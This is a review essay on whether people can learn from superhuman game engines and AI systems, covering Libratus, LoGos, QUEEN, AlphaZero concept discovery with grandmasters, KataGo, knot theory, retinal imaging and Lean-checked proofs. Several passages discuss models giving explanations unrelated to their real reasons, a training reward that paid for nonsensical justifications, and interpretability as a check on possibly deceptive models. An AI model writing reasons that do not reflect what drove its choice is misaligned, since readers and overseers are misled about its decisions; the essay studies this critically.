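Libratus, the poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, was known for bets of this size. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of an interview in which Libratus's developer, Noam Brown, recalls it betting around 10,000 dollars into a pot of 100 while experts sat for minutes deciding whether to call. Experts had avoided such bets because bad players made them for no reason, but they began to use them after the match. However, "bet more than the pot" is poor advice without the right hands and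 the right share of bluffs.

Professionals now train with such programs, but they can't memorize everything a solver recommends. After three shared cards are on the table, a player may hold any of 1,176 pairs of cards, each with its own percentages for how often to take each action. Players therefore group similar hands and use only a few bet sizes. When a solver mixes two actions for one hand, both earn the same on average against its own strategy, so always choosing one of them loses nothing against that strategy. But someone who simplifies every hand this way may never bluff, and an observant opponent will then fold to every bet.

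### Language models as commentators

A language model can put an engine's analysis into words, which should help players who find lines of moves hard to read. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as saying that people can still disagree with an engine but can no longer explain why. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a tree of Stockfish's best moves, with up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns, and o3 turned it into a short description of what to do.

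Thirty students then solved puzzles from a children's chess book with no help, with the book's explanation or with the model's description. Stockfish estimated their winning chance at the end of each puzzle. The opponent played the engine's first choice in an easier test, and in a harder one could choose whichever of three replies the student handled worst.

| Opponent's play | No help | Book's explanation | Model's description | Best possible |
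|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's first choice | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Most awkward of three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped the students. The model's text was slightly better along the main line, and the book's was slightly better when the opponent deviated from it, but these differences were small compared with the differences between students. Because the students could use the text while they played, the results show that they could follow it but don't show whether they learned anything they could use in other puzzles.

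On the harder puzzles, o3 itself gained more from the model's descriptions than from the book's, the opposite of the students' result. It also gained nothing from a list of a puzzle's concepts, such as "fork". Cui and colleagues conclude that language models are an imperfect substitute for people in judging explanations.

### Models that play and explain

A commentator that didn't choose the move can only guess why the engine preferred it, beyond what the engine's lines and scores show. Some recent language models choose their own moves and justify them. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LoGos, which plays Go at about the level of human professionals. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a language model connected to the network of the chess engine Leela. QUEEN reached an estimated rating of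 2697 on the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

Strong models that both choose a move and write the text explaining it might remove the problem of unexplained advice, because the text could in principle include the considerations behind the move. Dharna and colleagues cite LoGos as a sign that people can now learn more easily from superhuman models, because the models can justify their actions in English. However, neither LoGos nor QUEEN is superhuman. Leela's network plays better alone than as part of QUEEN, and Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

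Such models might also hide the problem. During the last stage of LoGos's training, the reward depended on how highly KataGo ranked the chosen move, how accurately LoGos predicted the winning chance, and whether the answer had the right format. It didn't depend on whether the reasons were true, so a good move with a nonsensical explanation could earn the full reward. Readers who check such a move with an engine will find that it is good and may conclude that the explanation is too.

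LoGos's explanations were much less reliable than its moves. Ma and colleagues asked strong amateur players to judge 226 of its answers. The move was correct in 218 of them, and the players judged 121 of the explanations for those moves correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong. Some of the wrong explanations misused Go terms, and some of the ambiguous ones were too general to be informative, such as a remark about "establishing strong positional influence".

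In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested one such term, atari. A move gives atari if it leaves an enemy group one move from capture. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in where one stone stood. In one position of each pair, a certain move gave atari and kept the game about even. In the other, the same move didn't give atari, and KataGo's estimate of the player's winning chance after it averaged about 5%.

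Chen and colleagues trained a small version of LoGos further to label moves and predict winning chances. It labelled both positions correctly in 14.6% of the pairs, and in 58.1% it labelled the move as atari both times. When it wrongly labelled the bad move as atari and had a clear preference, it preferred that move to a much better one 91% of the time, compared with 50% when its label was correct. It had a clear preference in at most about a tenth of these positions. They didn't test whether the label causes the preference. If it does, "I chose this move because it gives atari" would accurately explain why the model chose the move, even though the move doesn't give atari.

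Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN copies Leela's move and then invents a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 538 times. This is good evidence against simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose its own move and then write reasons unrelated to that choice. The order of the text doesn't show whether the analysis led to the choice, since their printed example names the best move before it analyzes any replies.

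Outside games, language models have also given reasoning that leaves out what influenced their answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old now, but the experiment shows that this can happen even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer.

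QUEEN's explanations also contain errors, with at least one mistake in about a third of the lines it predicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded QUEEN's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. Sol was grading its own work, and given the results of Cui and colleagues, its grades are weak evidence of what would help a person.

### Do the reasons carry over to other positions?

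Press and Golubev tested whether the ideas in an explanation hold beyond the positions that inspired them. They showed eight language models positions that followed from a good move and from a weaker one, and asked them for features that separated the two groups. They then tried each feature on 24 new positions. Eight came from the good move and eight from the weaker one. The other eight began with the good move, but the player later squandered the advantage. A feature's score was its lowest accuracy on the three groups.

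The average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. Many features were accidental, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which was true both after the good move and after the player had thrown the advantage away. A few were much better, including two that scored 87.5%. Press and Golubev then had each model collect features that were more common in winning than in losing positions and choose from those, which raised the averages to between 17% and 30%. The scoring is strict, since tossing a coin for every position would average about 35%. Even with the better method, a typical feature didn't reliably separate the positions.

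Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and chose the ones from the better method in 60% of 232 choices. The 95% range runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference. The study did not test whether reading the explanations improved anyone's play. Press and Golubev point out that their score measures how well ideas generalize, not whether they match the engine's reasoning.

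A player can still treat such an explanation as a hypothesis and check it with an engine. If a model's reason for a Go move is that it gives atari, the player can count the threatened group's free points, move one stone so that the atari disappears, and see whether KataGo still recommends the move. This takes about as much work as investigating the move with the engine alone, but the explanation gives the player an idea they might not have had.

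## Reading new concepts from inside the network

Researchers can look inside the engine's own network instead of relying on explanations added afterwards. When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, the layer's internal activity. If a pattern in those numbers represents an idea new to human players, people may be able to find that idea and learn it.

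### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Reading new concepts from a network's activity would have little chance of working if none of that activity matched concepts people recognize. So in 2022 McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that chess players already have. They treated a concept as a function that gives each position a number. The bishop pair, for example, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as king safety and threats, were scores taken from the hand-written evaluation of an older Stockfish.

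For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activity in one layer:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's numbers for a position. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the network. Such a formula can't compute much about chess by itself, so if it predicts king safety well in positions it wasn't trained on, the network must already have computed something close to king safety.

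Many probes succeeded, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. They did much worse on the raw board and on an untrained network, so the information came from AlphaZero's training. Most concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The piece values in AlphaZero's evaluation also settled close to the ones players use. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games by earlier and later versions. He described much the same order of learning, with piece values first and king safety later.

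A successful probe shows that the network contains a concept, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues point out that probing measures correlation, not causation. In their results, for example, a probe could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and the score had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation.

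They also couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or they may have dropped information that the network no longer needs once it is close to choosing a move.

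### From a line of moves to a concept vector

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut and colleagues published a method for finding new ones in 2023 and tested it on grandmasters. The journal version is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The program was already very good when it learned whatever led the stronger version to choose differently, because this happened late in training.

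AlphaZero's search provides a line it chose and other lines it examined and rated lower. Schut and colleagues assume that the chosen line contains more of some idea than the others do, and look for a concept vector that measures it. A concept vector is a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for one idea. In practice it is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer, and a position's score is v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … . The calculation is

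minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … 
subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activity after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activity after t moves of a worse one. The sum in the first row is the L1 norm of v. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the vector uses as few of the layer's numbers as it can.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. They are (5, 1) and then (6, 4) along the chosen line, and (3, 2) and then (4, 3) along the worse line. The first number is 2 higher in the chosen line at both steps. The second is 1 lower at the first step and 1 higher at the next. The vector (0.5, 0) puts the chosen line ahead by 1 at both steps, and no vector with a smaller norm does so. It gives no weight to the second number, which wasn't consistently higher in either line. The calculation needs a margin because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every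 inequality.

A real layer has far more numbers than a single pair of lines has steps, so many unrelated vectors could fit the pair. Schut and colleagues therefore also required the vector to fit worse lines that branch off from the chosen one at later moves. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequalities. If two lines were about equally good, the choice between them might be arbitrary, so such pairs can be left out.

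To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, then positions from grandmasters' games. For each set, they counted the independent patterns needed to reproduce all the activity in each layer. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The input showed no such difference, so AlphaZero's games don't simply contain more varied positions. The extra patterns are only a few percent of the total and may not be useful chess ideas, but they suggested that these layers were worth searching.

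### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most vectors from this procedure are useless to a player because they represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues removed these vectors with two filters.

For the first filter, they looked for the concept's prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector also scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They dropped the concept if the student didn't improve, which removed 97.6% of the concepts.

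After going through a small set of prototypes 50 times, the students that passed reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less on the prototypes. But students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was general chess skill, and the prototypes may simply have been good training material.

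The other filter asks whether a concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main patterns in the activity that human games produce, and again from those in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 initial concepts would pass both filters.

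The novelty score is a rough substitute for asking players which ideas are new to them. It measures which patterns human games seldom produce inside AlphaZero's network, so it would count an idea as new even if grandmasters knew it well but rarely got the chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then turned the prototypes into puzzles. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world titles. The published scores don't show who got which result.

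Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles at home and explained their thinking, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They had hours for each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
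|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint gives the fourth grandmaster a final score of 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version lists 7 of 15, which should make the gain about 9 percentage points, but it still gives the preprint's figure of 6.

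One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned covers both the puzzle with 21.Qd2 and the bishop move to g5 that provokes a pawn to h6. In the 21.Qd2 puzzle, White's king is on b1, and AlphaZero quietly moves the queen to d2. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster wrote that the queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4, and will be better placed if White later pushes the b-pawn. In one line, White pushes that pawn to b4 five moves later, in front of White's own king, and Black's queen takes it with check. White moves the king into the corner, then sacrifices another pawn and gives up a knight for a pawn to open lines. AlphaZero rates White as better at the end.

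This goes against what every player learns about keeping the king safe and holding on to material. The grandmaster called the pawn push "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, and later solved two of the four new ones.

The preprint's 18.a4 puzzle belongs to a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move, the advance of the edge pawn, but rejected it because of a black rook move to c5. They misjudged the position that would follow.

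### Did they learn the concepts?

All four grandmasters improved, but Schut and colleagues overstate how clear the improvement is. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But with a total gain of 11 puzzles and this mix of rises and falls, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still some evidence of a real improvement, though far from overwhelming.

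The puzzles before and after were different, so the later ones may have been easier. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could still be easier by chance. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that puzzle difficulty may have influenced the results, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

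A more serious problem is the lack of a control group. Anyone who spends hours with AlphaZero's solutions may notice that it often plays quiet moves and odd sacrifices, and start looking for such moves everywhere. That would raise the scores without teaching any of the chosen concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players already look for unobvious ideas, so a few examples should influence them less than weaker players. This is reasonable but untested. When they taught the student networks, they had some study random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. The same control would have suited the grandmasters, with a second group studying random positions.

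The scoring also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. The preprint applied no filter to remove puzzles in which another move was nearly as good, and it describes one puzzle, with the rook move 65.Rd1, as a poor one. A grandmaster could therefore lose a point for playing an equally strong move, or gain one by guessing which move AlphaZero chose. McGrath and colleagues had shown that such choices can be arbitrary. They trained AlphaZero four times and looked at its first guess for Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening. Two runs put about 90% on a knight move, and the other two put 86–89% on a pawn move. Many players today consider the two moves equally good.

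However, Schut and colleagues marked a correct move as wrong if the grandmaster's reasoning was wrong. This makes lucky guesses a less likely explanation of the improvement, though someone has to judge the reasoning.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt, which is that people often know an idea and spot it but miss a critical move somewhere in the variations. If so, the grandmasters failed the first puzzles mainly because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, rather than because they lacked the concept. The 18.a4 puzzle fits this explanation, but the grandmasters' improvement doesn't fit it easily, since a few hours with some puzzles are unlikely to make a world champion much better at calculating. The student networks are also evidence against it, because they improved at choosing moves without any search.

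It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned, because the concepts have no names. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind 21.Qd2 roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by placing pieces better. They concede that it isn't clear what unites the examples. They also drew a graph of how the new concepts relate to known ones, and it linked this concept with gaining space and with recapturing. They argue that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, because the words are already associated with those ideas, and that a really new concept may need a new term.

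That may be true, but then the grandmasters have learned something they can't easily teach. The study also didn't include altered puzzles, so it's unclear whether a grandmaster who had learned the concept would notice if moving one pawn made AlphaZero's plan stop working.

### Patterns of stones in Go

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a network's knowledge in terms of stones on the board, which players can see directly. The researchers studied the part of KataGo that estimates the winning chance, and looked for groups of stones that affect the estimate only when all the stones in the group are present.

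They convert White's winning chance p to v = log(p / (1 − p)), so that an even game scores 0 and a 73% chance scores about 1. Then they remove stones and see how v changes. For two stones A and B, the effect of having both is

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

If v is 1.1 with both stones, 0.2 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0 with neither, then I is 0.6, which is how much more the two stones are worth to White together than the sum of what each contributes alone. For larger groups, the formula adds and subtracts v for every subset in the same way, so that each group's effect excludes the effects of its smaller subsets.

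This pattern requires every stone in the group. Zhou and colleagues also include patterns in which any one stone is enough, such as when either of two stones would connect the same group. They call the patterns with a large effect "interaction primitives".

The number of boards to evaluate doubles with every stone that can be removed, so Zhou and colleagues varied only ten stones at a time and left the rest in place, which gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards. More than 90% of the possible patterns had little effect, and the remaining patterns could closely reproduce KataGo's estimate on all 1,024 boards. At first, most of these patterns involved many stones. KataGo's estimate levels off when one colour has far more stones than the other, which rarely happens in its training games. After the researchers corrected for this, the patterns became simpler and more likely to recur in other games.

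One position still needs 100 to 250 patterns, which the researchers consider too many to teach. They therefore picked sets of stones that appear in many patterns and gave each set a share of those patterns' effects. For example, a three-stone set gets three-fifths of the effect of a five-stone pattern that contains it. Professional players helped choose 50 such sets and tried to interpret them.

Some of these values made sense to the players. In one game, adding a particular white stone to a set lowered the set's value for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. But they had no explanation for other values. For example, one set of three stones was worth +1.00 to White, but exchanging a single stone for another changed the value to −1.15, an advantage for Black.

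Such a case could be new Go knowledge or a side effect of the method, since KataGo's estimates may be unreliable when so many stones are missing. Zhou and colleagues report no test of whether studying the patterns improved anyone's play. Players can look at the patterns, unlike the concept vectors, but Schut and colleagues have better evidence that people can learn from what their method finds.

### More recent networks

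Researchers now often read networks with tools that don't need a pair of good and bad lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) explains that networks compress many features into the same numbers, so a single number seldom has a single meaning. The tools address this by breaking a layer's activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person then looks at the positions that activate a feature most strongly and tries to say what they have in common.

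*Chessformer* (2026) applies this to the latest version of Maia, the network that predicts human moves. The network handles each square of the board separately, so researchers can see which squares a feature is active on, as well as which positions. Many features matched tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others, and were strongest on the squares involved. A coach could use this to show pupils where a tactic occurs. But a network trained on human moves can be expected to contain human tactics, and nobody learns a new one this way.

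Other researchers study whether a network uses the information it contains. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines how far ahead Leela's network has learned to look when it runs without search. One technique is to run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version, then copy part of the activity from one run into the other. If the preferred move changes, the copied activity affects the network's choice, which a probe cannot establish.

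Even then, a calculation inside the network does not necessarily determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in the same network, learned preferences for certain moves override the look-ahead. A player who learned the network's look-ahead and assumed it explained every move would sometimes be wrong.

### Learning from a model without deploying it

People could also read a network instead of asking it for advice. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described microscope AI, an idea from Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the inner workings of neural networks. Developers would train a powerful model but never let it act or advise anyone. People would study its network to extract the knowledge about the world it gained in training, then use that knowledge to make their own decisions.

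If people could learn new concepts by reading them from inside the network, nobody would have to follow an answer they couldn't check. The model would also have no opportunity to pursue harmful aims, because it would never act. A chess player who had learned AlphaZero's ideas this way could still use them during a game, when the engine is off.

The grandmaster study is encouraging for microscope AI, but it isn't a pure example, because Schut and colleagues had to run AlphaZero's search to find the concepts and used its moves to teach them. The grandmasters also still missed more than half of the final puzzles, all of which AlphaZero solves by definition, so people would give up a lot of strength by only studying the model. A company or army that used such a model directly would have a large advantage over one that only studied it, so microscope AI may be hard to sustain under competition.

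This approach also depends on whether people can read models much stronger than they are. Olah guessed that networks become easier to read as they approach human ability, because their ideas become clear and familiar, and harder again beyond it. The evidence from chess is slight. McGrath and colleagues found that during AlphaZero's training, probes became better at reading Stockfish's score for threats from the network, then somewhat worse as AlphaZero grew stronger. This fits Olah's guess, but the decline may only mean that AlphaZero's way of assessing threats had become better than Stockfish's crude formula.

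A model that can talk might help people read new concepts from inside a network. In 2025 Been Kim, who had worked on both AlphaZero studies, and several colleagues proposed "agentic interpretability", in which the model would work out through conversation what a person already understands and choose its explanations accordingly, as a good teacher does.

Such a model could help a grandmaster understand the unnamed concepts by suggesting what 21.Qd2 and the bishop move have in common and answering objections. But it would have to be right about its own network, and the mistaken explanations from LoGos show that a model can choose good moves and still explain them wrongly. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive people. Concept vectors and probes don't depend on the model's cooperation in the same way, so researchers could use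 them to check what it tells a player.

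## Understanding machine results in science and mathematics

Schut and colleagues could score their grandmasters because AlphaZero supplied an answer to every puzzle. Mathematicians and doctors who try to learn from a machine usually have no program that can grade their next step, so they need another check, such as a proof or a patient's record. Such a check can show that an idea is right, but it may show little about whether anyone understands it.

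### A network that pointed to a theorem

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if someone could bend one into the other without cutting it. Knot theorists tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that bending doesn't change. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares them to fingerprints. Some invariants, including a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Nobody knew of a direct link between the signature and the geometry.

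Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used a neural network to look for a relationship between a knot's geometry and its signature. According to a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the mathematicians chose about 12 geometric invariants and computed them, along with the signature, for 2.7 million knots. They then trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometry. According to TechTalks' *DeepMind's AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021), the network was right 78% of the time, far too often for coincidence. So there had to be a relationship, but the network's predictions didn't show what it was.

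The researchers next measured how much each input mattered:

importance of xᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over the knots

Here L is the network's error and xᵢ is one of the geometric invariants. If a small change in an invariant changes the error a lot, the network depends on that invariant. The error was most sensitive to three invariants, and a new network given only those three did almost as well as the original.

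All three describe the surface of a very thin tube around the knot. A trip once around the tube and a trip once along it each cover some distance in some direction. Mathematicians record these trips as two numbers, μ and λ, where μ has a real and an imaginary part. The mathematician Marc Lackenby and his colleagues worked out how to combine them:

slope = Re(λ/μ)

The signature is roughly half the slope. For a made-up knot with λ = 20 and μ = 1 + 2i, λ/μ = 4 − 8i. The slope is the real part, 4, so the signature should be about 2.

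"Roughly" is not good enough for a theorem, so the mathematicians had to say how large the error could be. They first conjectured that

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large collections of knots agreed with this, but it was false. The mathematicians built knots that broke it, and then proved a different bound:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

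The new quantity r, the injectivity radius, is roughly half the length of the shortest loop in the space around the knot. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), the mathematicians' own paper, uses heavily twisted knots to show that the theorem fails without r.

The proof also explains what determines how close the signature must be to half the slope. A knot can form the edge of many different surfaces, much as a wire frame can hold different soap films. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland lets mathematicians calculate the signature from any of these surfaces. The new paper shows that the volume and r limit how complex the simplest surface can be. The simpler the surface, the closer the signature must be to half the slope. None of this reasoning came from the network, which had only helped the mathematicians decide what to investigate.

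Davis thinks the network's contribution was small, since its only result was that three particular inputs largely predict the signature. He adds that deep learning usually has little advantage over other statistical methods on problems like this. His criticism seems fair, but it doesn't make the discovery less useful. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022), by researchers who also apply machine learning to knots, calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result in the area so far.

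Extraction was easier here than with AlphaZero because the network's inputs were quantities that mathematicians had already named. Once they learned which three mattered, they could use that finding immediately. AlphaZero's inputs are the squares of a chessboard, and knowing which squares mattered would rarely give a player an idea. The mathematicians could also use proof, which is a better check than any engine. When the data misled them, they found the mistake by trying to prove the conjecture.

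### What a network sees in the eye

Results in medicine can rarely be proved, and the useful inputs often have no names. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors can't do this and had no reason to think that anyone could. The network's AUC was 97%, meaning that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, it would rank them correctly 97% of the time. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result.

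Later replications scored somewhat lower. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, doctors without programming skills trained a network on 84,743 photographs. Its accuracy was about 86.5% on photographs from the same collection and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Among the hospital photographs, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision. The doctors concluded that the network probably relies on the fovea.

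A different network seems to rely on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Both findings identify only a region, so a doctor who hears that the fovea matters still doesn't know which feature to look for in it.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (PNAS Nexus, 2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained a network to recognize sex from photographs of the retina, then studied heat maps of the parts of each photograph that influenced its answer. From these they wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas might differ. They measured all 14 features in photographs they had not used to form the hypotheses, and nine showed a clear difference. When they measured those nine in another set of photographs, five still differed. In men's eyes,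 the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

The second set of photographs was important because it helped rule out hypotheses that had passed the first test by luck. If none of the 14 hypotheses had been true and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an average of 0.7 would have passed the first test, but only 0.035 would have passed both.

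Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterwards they did much better, by 2.63 standard deviations. That figure compares the gain with the spread of people's scores. If everyone starts out guessing, the scores lie close together, so even a moderate gain in accuracy can be many standard deviations.

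In some ways this is better evidence of extraction than the grandmaster study, because there were more participants and the features have names and can be seen in a photograph. But the study compares the same ophthalmologists before and after training, so it doesn't show how much they would have learned from labelled photographs alone, which is the comparison Michie asked for. The network may also have used features other than these five, though the explanation would still be useful because the five are real differences between men and women.

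Doctors don't need a photograph to find out a patient's sex, but the researchers chose this problem because the right answer is in the medical record, so they could check every step. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari and colleagues turned to whether eye damage from diabetes looks different in men and women, a question that matters to patients. They used 2,967 photographs and matched the two groups for age, ethnicity and disease severity, among other things. Without the matching, a network could appear to detect sex when it was really detecting that one group was older or sicker.

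### What a checked proof settles

Computers can now do some of the grading in mathematics, and it has become more important that they do. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' on nearly 90% of them. When the organizers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it argued that the humans had made the mistakes. It turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

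A program called Lean can check a proof without relying on an expert. A Lean proof is computer code that spells out every step, and a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

A reader of a proof checked in Lean still has to know what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its natural numbers, which include 0. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

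An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. In one machine-checked proof of it, the definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, there is no known claim that anyone has carefully checked all the relevant definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the program managed to prove it.

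The Lean code that comes with a paper sometimes proves less than the paper does. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, so readers are at fault if they assume that a result has been checked because it comes with Lean code.

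The kernel can also have bugs, and AI agents are good at finding them. After finding such bugs in August, Lean's developers began shipping Lean with four additional kernels, so a user can check one proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

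The length of such a proof is a poor guide to how well people understand it. Huxiu's *Mathematics Has Fallen to AI, How Long Can Physics Hold Out?* (2026) puts the code for the Riemann hypothesis at about 17 million lines. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores to check it, yet people have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. Formal code is long because it leaves nothing out. Fermat's Last Theorem also has a proof that people wrote for each other, whereas another Huxiu article reports that critics complain the manuscript for the Riemann hypothesis is hard to follow.

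### A month to find out what was proved

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI asked outside experts to be "shepherds" for the result. DoNews' *Has OpenAI Made Good Chen-Ning Yang's Regret?* (2026) lists their duties as understanding the proof, verifying it, writing an account people could follow, checking the credit given to earlier work, and deciding how to publish the material.

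The committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, started with the definitions. On 3 November they were still comparing the formal definitions with the ones normally used in physics and mathematics, and hoped to finish "very soon". *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) announced on 25 November that the committee had checked the first submission. Some of the world's leading experts therefore needed about a month to establish what one proof showed.

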